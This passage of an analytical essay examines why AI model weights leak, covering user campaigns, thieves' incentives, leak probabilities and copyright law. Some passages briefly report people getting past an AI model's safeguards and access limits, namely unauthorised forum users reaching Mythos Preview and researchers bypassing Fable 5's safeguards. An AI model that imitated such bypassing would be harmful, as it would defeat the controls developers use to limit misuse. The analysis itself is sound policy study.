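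The July coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o had rated it a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. The report is a reasonable starting point, but it dates from August 2024, seven months before the version the coalition wanted. It also rated the model's persuasiveness a borderline medium risk, which matters because many users are emotionally attached to the model.

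The demand for weights was a small part of the #keep4o movement. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to sort 61,846 #keep4o posts published between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 11,613 asked OpenAI to restore or maintain access. Only 976, or 3.54%, asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes fixed versions and local copies as well as open weights. Wu had not yet checked how reliably the model sorted demands, so the exact count may change, but modest errors would not close the gap.

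Petitions show a similar gap. By October 11, 2026, 23,930 people had signed one asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, while a February petition for the weights, apparently *Save GPT-4o*, had 472 signatures. Its organisers wanted a non-commercial research licence. Damore's petition had 1,966 signatures by May. Most people apparently wanted the service back and had little interest in running a large model themselves.

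People who asked for preservation tended to give different reasons from those who asked for access. In Wu's data, 27.1% of preservation posts appealed to public value or social ethics, compared with 12.3% of access posts. Trust and emotional continuity appeared in 15.2% of preservation posts and 24.7% of access posts. The preservation posts' reasoning resembles an archivist's more than that of a customer who has lost a favourite product, although many posts gave no reason.

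Campaigners have mostly responded by building substitutes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on these efforts shortly before GPT-4o's retirement. Damore announced guides to two local builds, one using a model with 7 billion weights and the other a model with 67 billion. In a petition update titled *999*, campaigners wrote "What they deprecated, we now distribute", referring to local assistants meant to offer a similar experience. The line could be mistaken for news of a leak, but it did not refer to OpenAI's weights.

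Someone who leaks a model to preserve it would probably act near the withdrawal date, publish the original file unaltered and encourage mirrors. But someone who fears only deletion can keep a private copy and wait instead of publishing, and a developer can remove most of their motive by promising to keep the weights. According to 量子位, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Such a promise would not help people who want to talk to the model again, but it would satisfy the independent developer who wrote *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a forum post asking whether OpenAI keeps retired weights, even in storage that outsiders cannot reach.

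### Grievance

Leakers who act out of anger usually want the target to know their reasons. In 2021, someone published source code and business data from the streaming service Twitch. The leaker called Twitch's community a "toxic cesspool" and said the aim was to "foster more disruption and competition", according to The Record's *Twitch source code and business data leaked on 4chan*. The leaker labelled the release "part one", which kept up the pressure on the company.

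Artists with early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora made a similar protest in November 2024. They opened the tool to the public for a few hours, objecting to doing unpaid testing and publicity for a rich company. Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction's *Anonymous #4*, an unsigned essay about the leak, compares it with the LLaMA torrent but says it was never going to be a "checkmate". The artists had access to a service, not the weights, so OpenAI could switch it off.

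None of the recorded leaks of weights came with a comparable complaint. The joke about Meta's form hints at irritation but is mild beside the Twitch message. This may be because weights are a poor way to expose wrongdoing. A journalist can read a company's emails or payroll, but can learn little from a file of several billion numbers until somebody runs experiments on it. Researchers might find copyrighted text that the model had memorised, for example, but an employee with access to the weights could probably find more direct evidence. Grievance better explains leaks meant to cost the developer money.

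### Why thieves and states usually keep the file

Publishing stolen weights destroys most of their resale value. Suppose a company would pay a thief $5 million for a closed model because its competitors do not have it. Once the weights are on a public torrent, the company and its competitors can download them for nothing. Publication would also alert the developer to the theft. A thief who runs the model as a cheap private service has the same reasons to keep the weights secret.

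A thief can use stolen weights for extortion by threatening to publish them unless the developer pays, but loses that leverage once they are public. Publishing can still make sense as a punishment, because it makes the next victim take the threat seriously. The hacking group Lapsus$ used this method against the chip maker Nvidia in 2022, demanding changes to its products and releasing some of the files it had stolen. An extortionist would probably send a demand first, set a deadline and perhaps publish a sample as proof, but no public account of a weights leak describes any of this. The intruders who took NovelAI's weights published them so soon after the attack that there was hardly time to negotiate.

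Governments have even more reason to keep stolen weights secret. A state that steals a rival's best model gains an advantage over everyone who lacks it, and publishing the weights would give the model to the state's other rivals. Publication would also reveal the intrusion, and the state might lose its access to the developer's network, which it could have used to steal the next model.

Publication would make sense for a state or company that cared more about hurting the developer than about using the model. A government whose own laboratories were far behind might gladly wipe out a foreign company's income. A commercial rival might want the same result, but it would take a serious legal risk and would have to compete with the free model. There is no public evidence that anyone has leaked weights for this purpose, but that is only mildly reassuring, because an anonymous post would look much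 the same whether it came from a hobbyist or an intelligence service.

A file taken for profit can become public later. Each buyer is another person who could leak it, and a seller who finds no buyer may give up and publish it. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put hacking tools from the US National Security Agency up for auction, attracted few bids and later released many of the tools for free. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or whether it cared about the money.

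### What research on piracy adds

People shared papers and software without permission long before they shared model weights, and researchers have asked them why. Gardner and Gardner (2017), in *Fast and Furious (at Publishers)*, surveyed people who requested or supplied academic papers through social media and found that their motives were either practical or ideological. Sci-Hub is a website that offers millions of papers without the publishers' permission. In a 2016 survey by the journal *Science*, about half of those who used it or similar sites gave lack of access as their main reason. Roughly a quarter objected to publishers' profits, and fewer chose convenience. The respondents were volunteers, and most were presumably readers of papers rather than suppliers.

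Software piracy looks more like a sport. Rehn (2004), in *The Politics of Contraband*, described an "honor economy" in which groups compete to be first to release copied programs and gain standing from what they give away. Members care about speed and quality, and money does little for their standing. This is close to Presser's pleasure in getting a fast, reliable mirror running before morning.

These findings apply best to the people who mirror, convert and merge weights after a leak. There are many of them, they often belong to communities that can reward them, and each adds a little to something already public. The first publisher runs a much greater risk of discovery than someone who shares a paper or pirates software, because only a few people may hold a closed model's weights. A researcher who passes on a paper shares something that thousands of libraries already hold, often with the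 author's approval, and a software pirate can start from a copy bought in a shop.

Surveys also describe typical contributors, but one person is enough to leak a model. If a thousand people hold a file and 999 of them would never share it, the typical holder's motives hardly matter. The finding that most people who share papers have practical or ideological reasons helps to explain why a leaked model spreads, but is little help in predicting which recipient will leak the next one.

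## How price and restricted access change the incentive

High prices and restricted access both give people a reason to want a leaked copy. That reason is stronger when the model is cheaper to run and the lawful alternatives are worse. The largest models now need so much hardware that few individuals could run a leaked one alone, though many companies and governments could. But restricting who receives the weights also reduces the number of people who could leak them.

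### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a developer sells access to a closed model. Someone who switches to a leaked copy saves the price of the service but has to pay for a computer to run the model. The copy also carries risks: the developer might sue, or the files might contain malware. Multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected legal and security cost. The leaked copy saves money only if

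running cost + expected legal and security cost < price of the service

If the paid service costs $100 a month and the leaked copy costs $60 a month to run, switching to the copy saves money only if the expected legal and security cost is below $40 a month. That cost may be a few dollars for a student whom nobody is likely to sue. A bank has regulators, customers and enough money to be worth suing. If it faces a 1% chance of losing $50 million, its expected cost is $500,000, which would exceed the saving unless its bill for the service were very large.

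When the developer refuses access, there is no price to compare. The best lawful alternative is then usually an open-weight model, and the leaked copy is worth having only if

extra value over the best open-weight model > extra running cost + expected legal and security cost

The extra value of a better model varies widely between users. Someone who wants summaries of long documents may gain nothing from it, while a team searching for software flaws may gain a lot.

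Many paying customers have only partial access to a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the model's filters to block many harmless cybersecurity requests as a safety margin. The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this retention had "real costs" with customers. A security tester or a law firm might therefore prefer a private copy even if it cost as much as the service.

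All this concerns demand, which affects the first person to publish the weights only indirectly. When many people want a model and cannot afford it, that person has a larger and more grateful audience.

### From one rented processor to a hundred

LLaMA was cheap to run. In the interview posted under the name shawwn, Presser said that the largest version would run on one A100, a data-centre processor that rented for about $2 an hour. Running it continuously would have cost $48 a day, but a hobbyist who used it for 20 hours a month would have paid $40. Fitting it on one A100 requires compression, because the processor holds at most 80 GB, enough for the weights at 8 bits each but not at 16. Presser noted that such a model would usually need eight A100s, a server far beyond most hobbyists' means.

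Meta did not sell access to LLaMA, so the people it turned down had to choose between the leaked copy and what they could get elsewhere. Presser put the largest earlier public language model at 20 billion weights, overlooking BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model released in 2022. But BLOOM was generally weaker than LLaMA and needed much more hardware. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, but not a copy that people could run privately. For about $40 a month, the leak let hobbyists privately run a model of LLaMA's quality, which they could not otherwise have done.

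In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that running a leading 2026 model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that week in April, would take around 100 H100s (the successor to the A100) and cost about $10,000 a day. Even then, the answers might come slowly. He assumed the model might have about 8 trillion weights, a guess based on its price and on estimates of other models' sizes, and warned readers not to treat these numbers as ground truth. The numbers are consistent with each other, since 100 H100s with 80 GB each hold 8,000 GB, the size of 8 trillion weights at 8 bits each. In practice, the operator would need more processors or stronger compression, because the software also needs memory for its working data.

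At $10,000 a day, the model would cost about 200 times as much to run as LLaMA, or $3.65 million a year. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Ignoring input costs, $10,000 would buy 80 million output tokens. A leaked copy would save money only for someone who needed more than that every day, an average of about 930 tokens a second. Someone who needed one million a day would pay Anthropic $125, far less than the $10,000 needed to run a leaked copy.

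A lower official price further raises the number of tokens a leaked copy must sell to break even. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If it needed the same hardware as the earlier model, a leaked copy would break even at 250 million output tokens a day, or about 2,900 a second, which the rented processors might not be able to produce. The two models may differ in size, so this shows only how strongly the break-even point depends on price.

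For a company, $3.65 million a year is about the payroll of a small engineering team, and for most governments it is trivial. A company within reach of the developer's lawyers would probably worry more about a lawsuit than the hardware bill, while a foreign intelligence service would worry about neither. High running costs therefore exclude most of the hobbyists who made LLaMA and Miqu popular, but not the organisations best able to exploit a powerful model. Lambert found this fairly reassuring, as he expected better tools to reach the best attackers but not internet users at large.

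Individuals could still pool their money. A thousand people sharing a $10,000 daily bill would each pay $10 a day, or $300 a month. But whoever ran the shared service would be easy to sue and would need a cloud company willing to rent out the machines. The barrier may also fall with time, since people who can't afford to run the model this year can keep the weights until hardware gets cheaper.

### More holders, more chances

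The number of people who hold the file matters even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. Suppose that each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of leaking it over some period, and that what one does has no bearing on what the others do. Each keeps the file private with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

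| Chance that any one holder leaks | 10 holders | 100 holders | 2,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |

If each holder of the weights independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, a leak would become more likely than not at 693 holders. The 0.1% figure is invented, and there are too few known cases to replace it with a measured one. LLaMA leaked within about a week of its release, while OPT-175B apparently had still not leaked when LLaMA did.

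The simple formula can greatly overstate the chance of a leak from a large group because it assumes that holders leak independently. That assumption is doubtful, since holders often share an employer, a contractor or a storage system. Suppose their shared security is equally likely to be sound, in which case nobody leaks, or poor, in which case each holder has a 0.2% chance of leaking. The average chance per holder is still 0.1%. With 100 holders, the chance of at least one leak falls only from 9.5% to 9.1%. With 2,000, it falls from 86% to 49%, because half the time the shared security protects everyone.

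The calculation can also understate the risk of a leak. One of 2,000 recipients may feel harder to identify than one of ten, and so be more willing to leak, which means that each recipient's chance of leaking, *p*, grows with the number of recipients, *n*. Recipients also differ. If 99 of them each have a 0.01% chance of leaking and one careless recipient has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%, nearly all of it due to one person. Replacing that person with another careful recipient would cut the chance to about 1%, so choosing recipients well can matter more than limiting their number.

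Customers of a hosted service never hold the model's weights, so even a million new subscribers would not increase the number of people who could leak them. Those people are the staff at the developer, and perhaps at the cloud companies it uses, who can access the weights. In a gated release, each approval adds at least one complete copy, often accessible to a whole laboratory or company. A developer that wants to meet demand without making a leak more likely is therefore better off selling cheap access to a hosted model than distributing the weights.

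### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took roughly this approach with Mythos Preview, but it neither sold access widely nor priced it cheaply. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements.

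Anthropic's "gated research preview" gave partners access to the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without releasing the weights.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced, despite the limits on who could use it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI. Its members had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was investigating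 and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that the incident "was bound to happen". The holder calculation also applies to accounts. If 2,000 users each had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be 86%. This does not apply to the weights, which none of those users had. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but the incident is weak evidence for that because it relied on a contractor's lucky guess.

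Critics objected to the restriction itself. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limiting access concentrates control in a few companies and US agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Lambert also thought it untenable for the world to rely on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

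Anthropic agreed that the restriction could not last. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. It argued that the partners could use the months before then to fix flaws, and reported that they had already found more than 10,000 serious ones. This is a good reason for a delay, but it offers little to organisations left off the list, and attackers may be examining their software too.

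Lambert and the Stimson Center both wanted strong open-weight models and better defences, and neither proposed leaking the model. Still, an employee who shared their worry about concentrated power might see a leak as a remedy. Lowering the price would not remove that motive, though wider access might. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists at about a third of the preview's price.

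### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic's hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. On June 9, 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On June 12, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

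The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic says the government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

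For those 18 days, no customer could get Fable 5 at any price. The best lawful substitute was still quite good at the work that had caused the alarm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series. A leaked copy of Fable 5 would have added nothing for that task, although Anthropic maintained that the underlying model was better than any other at harder attacks.

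The suspension was probably too short to create much demand for a leak, but it gave customers outside the United States a reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by adopting Chinese AI. A government planning for the long term can lawfully protect itself against losing access by using an open-weight model, provided it can accept a somewhat weaker one.

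### What media piracy suggests

Research on films, music and software gives a better idea of how price and availability affect unauthorised copying. Karaganis's 2011 book *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* presents three years of work by about 35 researchers in Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Bolivia. It attributes piracy mainly to high prices, low incomes and cheap technology. Relative to local incomes, a CD, a DVD or a copy of Microsoft Office cost five to ten times as much in Brazil, Russia or South Africa as in the United States or Europe.

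An earlier paper from the project, also titled *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* (Karaganis, 2010), compares prices by converting each local price into the amount that would take the same share of average income in the United States. In India, a legal DVD of *The Dark Knight* cost $14, equivalent to $635 for an American. A pirated copy cost $1.20, equivalent to $54. Prices fell where local companies competed for customers. After the Indian distributor Moser Baer started a price war in 2007, legal copies of Indian films became cheap enough to compete with the better pirated discs.

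The researchers found no sign that a decade of tougher enforcement had reduced the supply of pirated goods. They had strong evidence that most people could not afford legal copies, but weaker evidence about how far piracy would have fallen if legal copies had been cheaper, because the teams in each country used different methods and mostly described existing markets.

For *Global Online Piracy Study*, Poort, Quintais and colleagues (2018) surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries about music, films, series, books and games, and compared how many people in each country had used illegal and legal sources. Japan and Germany had about one user of illegal sources for every three users of legal ones, while in Thailand and Indonesia the two groups were almost equal in size. Across the 13 countries, the ratio of illegal-source users to legal-source users tended to fall as income rose.

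In every country studied and for each type of content, at least 95% of pirates also used legal sources, and they typically consumed twice as much legally as people who never pirated. Piracy replaced some legal consumption, but the researchers estimated that it displaced at most about 4.1% of legal viewings of blockbuster films. Google, which paid for the study, has an interest in the question because copyright holders send it many demands to remove material.

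A follow-up article, summarised in Copyright Evidence's *Quintais and Poort (2019)*, concludes that piracy declined mainly because of affordable legal supply, not enforcement. That is plausible, but a comparison of 13 countries cannot establish it, because richer countries also differ from poorer ones in their courts, payment systems and range of legal services.

The European Union's intellectual property office has newer figures on visits to pirate websites. *Trends in Digital Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024) reports that piracy grew until the end of 2021 and then levelled off at about 10.2 visits per internet user a month. Software accounted for 0.9 of the 10.2 visits in 2023. The overall rate has since fallen to 9.2, according to *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026). The office's research also linked higher incomes and greater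 awareness of legal services to less piracy, as TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* reported.

None of these studies measures demand for leaked model weights. Zhang and colleagues' research on NovelAI comes closer, but it measured the leak's effect on the market for drawings, not whether a lower subscription price would have kept people from using the leaked model. The model's spread in China, where many people could not subscribe to foreign services, fits the pattern in the piracy studies.

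The comparison with film piracy is limited in two ways. Watching a pirated film costs almost nothing, but running a leaked model may require expensive hardware, so a high price should drive fewer people to leaked weights than to pirated films. The surveys also count consumers, whereas a single holder of the weights can leak them.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

A good open-weight model competes with a leaked one on almost every term in the cost model. The open-weight model carries little legal risk, and people can download it from the developer's page instead of trusting an anonymous upload. Companies can also host it openly and compete on price, so users who cannot afford the hardware can pay by the token. A leaked model of the same size has no lawful hosting market, so its running costs put it out of an individual's reach.

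How much a leaked model would add depends on how far open models lag behind proprietary ones. Lambert estimated the lag at 6 to 18 months. Stimson Center cites him for a narrower range of 6 to 9 months and concludes that an open model as capable as Mythos would exist within a year. But in his April essay, Lambert said researchers still had to test whether the lag in cybersecurity was that long. He was fairly optimistic that open models would keep up in coding, because people can use public data to learn how to improve them at it, but he expected them to fall further behind in general ability.

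The lag also determines how quickly a leaked file loses its appeal. If open models catch up after nine months, a copy leaked on the day of release has a nine-month lead, but one leaked six months later has a lead of only three months. With an 18-month lag, the later copy would still be a year ahead. Miqu still competed with Mistral's open models when it leaked, but Mistral soon had better ones. If Lambert is right that the gap in general ability will widen, leaked copies of the best closed models will keep their value longer, and demand for them could grow even as open models improve.

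Size is a smaller obstacle for open developers than it was in April, when Lambert put the largest open-weight models at about 1 trillion weights. Alibaba has since released one with 2.4 trillion. Such a model may still be worse than the best closed models at long, varied tasks, even if it scores well on standard tests.

Some people would want a particular model even if another one matched its abilities perfectly. Many of the GPT-4o campaigners already had access to newer and more capable models but still wanted GPT-4o.

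## Copyright in weights and the use of takedown notices

US copyright law probably does not protect most model weights, though no court appears to have decided the question. Hosts usually remove leaked copies anyway when a developer sends a takedown notice, because ignoring it could expose them to a lawsuit. Weights may also contain copies of other people's songs, articles and pictures, though this is disputed. If they do, the copyright owners may have a claim against anyone who republishes a leaked file, even if the developer has none.

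### The case against copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright requires a human author and that weights do not have one. In its March 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office required a person to have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compared a prompt to a customer's instructions to a commissioned artist, who decides how to depict the subject the customer chose. The office therefore refuses to register pictures that a model made from a prompt alone.

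US courts also require a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image that he said his software had made by itself. He lost, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). But Thaler claimed no creative role for himself, so his case did not settle how much a person has to contribute.

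Henderson and Lemley think that training a model resembles prompting one. Engineers choose the data, the design and the training method, and an automated, partly random process then sets the weights. Researchers who want a model with a particular political outlook, for instance, collect texts that express it and train the model until its answers reflect that outlook. They know what kind of answers they want, but they don't choose whether a certain weight should be 0.1 or 0.2. In a model with 65 billion weights, nobody could set more than a tiny fraction of them by hand.

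They also argue that copyright may not protect weights because weights are functional. US copyright does not cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, whatever form it takes. Weights determine the calculations that turn an input into an output, so a court could treat them as a method of operation even if it accepted that they had a human author. A developer claiming copyright would therefore have to win on both authorship and function.

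### Replies to Henderson and Lemley

US copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, even though it is as unreadable as a weights file and just as functional. An appeals court held this in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. This answer is good on authorship but less convincing on function, because courts protect object code even though its whole purpose is to make a machine work.

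A developer could also argue that a model's function does not determine its weights, because two training runs that start from different random weights can produce models of similar ability with very different final weights. But this argument also weakens the claim to authorship, since the differences come from chance and not from anyone's creative choice.

Developers shape a model by filtering data, writing sample answers, rating outputs and adjusting the training when they dislike the results. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises the possibility that this high-level control is enough for authorship. Photography offers some support, because the US Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author even though a camera records the picture. But a photographer can usually foresee the picture, whereas engineers can't predict the weights or interpret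 most of them afterwards. Developers can now edit some behaviours precisely by changing particular weights. Those edits may be their best claim to authorship, though the claim would cover only a small part of the file.

Another reply is that the model is a compilation of its training data. US law protects an original selection or arrangement of material, but the Supreme Court found in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory was not original enough. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available and filtering it automatically meets the standard. People who picked a small dataset by hand would have a better case. But their copyright would be in the dataset, and someone who leaks the weights has not copied the dataset in any straightforward sense.

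The authorship objection seems the harder one to overcome. No court had heard a test case when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, and there appears to have been no ruling since on whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* also describes their status as unsettled. Developers have a reason not to seek a ruling, since a company that sued over one leaked model and lost would weaken its claim to its other models.

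### The EU database right and UK computer-generated works

European Union law gives database makers a separate right, which requires investment instead of creativity. It lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold it. Mistral, which is French, could therefore try to claim it for Miqu, at least for the retraining it paid for. Meta and Anlatan, as US companies, could not claim it for LLaMA or NovelAI's model.

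Weights probably do not count as a database. The EU's top court has described a database as a collection of independent items that keep their value when separated. Wolters Kluwer points to a later ruling in which the court accepted a topographical map as a database, taking into account the information's value to anyone interested in it. But unlike a road taken from a map, which is still informative to a driver, a single weight provides no useful information outside its model.

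The investment must also go into finding, checking or presenting data that already exists. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the court ruled that money spent on creating data does not count. Training seems to create the weights, but Wolters Kluwer suggests that it could count as an intensive way of structuring the existing training data. A court might accept that, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. If it did, the right could also cover derivative models that reuse a substantial part of the original weights.

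Developers have a more direct argument under UK law. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a literary or artistic work that a computer generates without a human author can have copyright for 50 years. The legal author is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work, and a company that organised and paid for a training run fits that description quite well.

To rely on the UK rule that gives copyright to computer-generated works, the company would have to persuade a court that a file of numbers is a literary work, a category that includes tables and computer programs. It would also have to show that the weights are original, which UK courts now take to mean that they are an author's own intellectual creation. That is hard to show for a work that by definition has no human author. Litigants have rarely relied on the rule, and in December 2024 the government began consulting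 on whether to abolish it.

### Copies of training works inside the weights

A song that a model has memorised may be protected by copyright even if the weights as a whole are not. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, has won two cases on this point in the Munich Regional Court. In the first, on November 11, 2025, the court found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained song lyrics that users could extract. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

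The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI could not rely on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court applied the exception to the preparation of training data but not to the training of the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

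The second case concerned Suno, a US company whose models generate music. GEMA's testers prompted Suno with the lyrics, title and style of six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, a commentary on the case, they made between 4 and 176 attempts at each work and submitted one output per work. On July 31, 2026, the court found that the melodies and harmonies must have come from the model, since the prompts contained none.

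The number of attempts makes this evidence weaker than a match on the first attempt would be. Even so, a model is unlikely to match a long, distinctive melody by chance in 176 attempts. A match with a short, common phrase would be much weaker evidence. The court stressed that not all models memorise their training data, and its findings cover only the six works and two versions of Suno's model.

Suno argued that its weights contained only general statistical patterns. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court disagreed and compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Those formats discard detail but still hold a copy of the work. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), the court prohibited, among other things, storing the works in the models and offering in Germany the model trained on them. Suno can still appeal.

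The High Court in London reached a different result on November 4, 2025, in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the main remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures.

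The judge in the Getty Images case accepted that an imported "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a downloaded model can count as one. But Getty lost because the judge found that "the model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Cripps, *AI training on trial*).

The London and Munich rulings conflict on how to treat weights, but the facts also differed. GEMA had shown the Munich court outputs that closely matched particular songs, while Getty had dropped its claim about outputs by the end of the trial. Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy of the work. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of that phrase, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported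 in 2026 that the case was going before the Court of Appeal.

The EU's top court may settle the question for member states in a case brought by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, over Google's Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court thought Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright. The judges do not have to follow the adviser, and liability for a response would not by itself settle whether the weights contain a copy.

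### What this means for someone who republishes the file

Under the Munich court's reasoning, anyone who stores a model with memorised songs on a German server is copying the songs. Suno offered its model as a service, but someone who posts the weights for download gives the public the same songs in another form. The court might well treat that as infringement too. The developer's permission would be no defence, because the developer cannot authorise copying on GEMA's behalf.

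The claim would belong to the songwriters, not the developer, and they would have to prove memorisation of each work. A leak makes this easier because anyone with the file can test the model as often as they like without the developer's filters. In the UK, by contrast, a songwriter or photographer would currently have to explain why the High Court's reasoning in Getty did not apply.

A developer could try the same argument with text of its own. Henderson and Lemley imagine a company that writes a document, trains its model to memorise it and then claims that every copy of the weights includes a copy of the document. They think companies are unlikely to argue this in court, because it would help the authors and publishers who are suing them for training on copyrighted works. Those plaintiffs say that the models contain copies of the works.

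### How a US takedown notice works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects websites from copyright claims over files that their users upload, provided the sites follow its rules on complaints. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the procedure:

1. The copyright owner checks that it owns the work and that the copy is unauthorised. It then sends a notice identifying both, and declares under penalty of perjury that the sender has authority to act.
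2. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, but leaves the parties to argue over whether the claim is right. If the complaint covers a whole repository, as GitHub calls a project's online folder, it disables the repository promptly. If the complaint covers only some files, the user first gets about one business day to remove them.
3. The user can send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake. This means giving a name and address and accepting the authority of a US court.
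4. The owner then has to sue the user to keep the material offline. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* gives a period of 10 to 14 days, after which the company restores the material if it has not heard of a lawsuit.

Under these rules, a file can stay offline indefinitely without anyone deciding whether copyright covers it. The host does not decide, and a user who posted a leaked model anonymously will rarely want to object, because that means giving the developer a name and address. If the user does object, the developer has to go to court to keep the file offline. For a work of US origin, the developer normally has to apply to register the copyright first, and would have to tell the Copyright Office which person wrote the weights.

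A host has little reason to resist a takedown notice, because keeping one user's free project online earns it almost nothing. GitHub notes that a single infringement claim can carry damages of up to $150,000. Even if a host thinks there is only a 10% chance that copyright covers a particular set of weights, ignoring the notice could carry an expected cost of up to $15,000, plus legal fees.

The DMCA also prohibits bypassing technical locks. When a complaint alleges this, GitHub's lawyers and engineers review the claim, and the company leaves the material up if they cannot tell who is right. An ordinary copyright notice about weights gets no such review, although the law on weights is at least as uncertain.

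### Meta's notice of March 2023

On March 20, 2023, about 18 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) identified the work as LLaMA, linked to the company's announcement, and named one repository as infringing, Shawn Presser's llama-dl.

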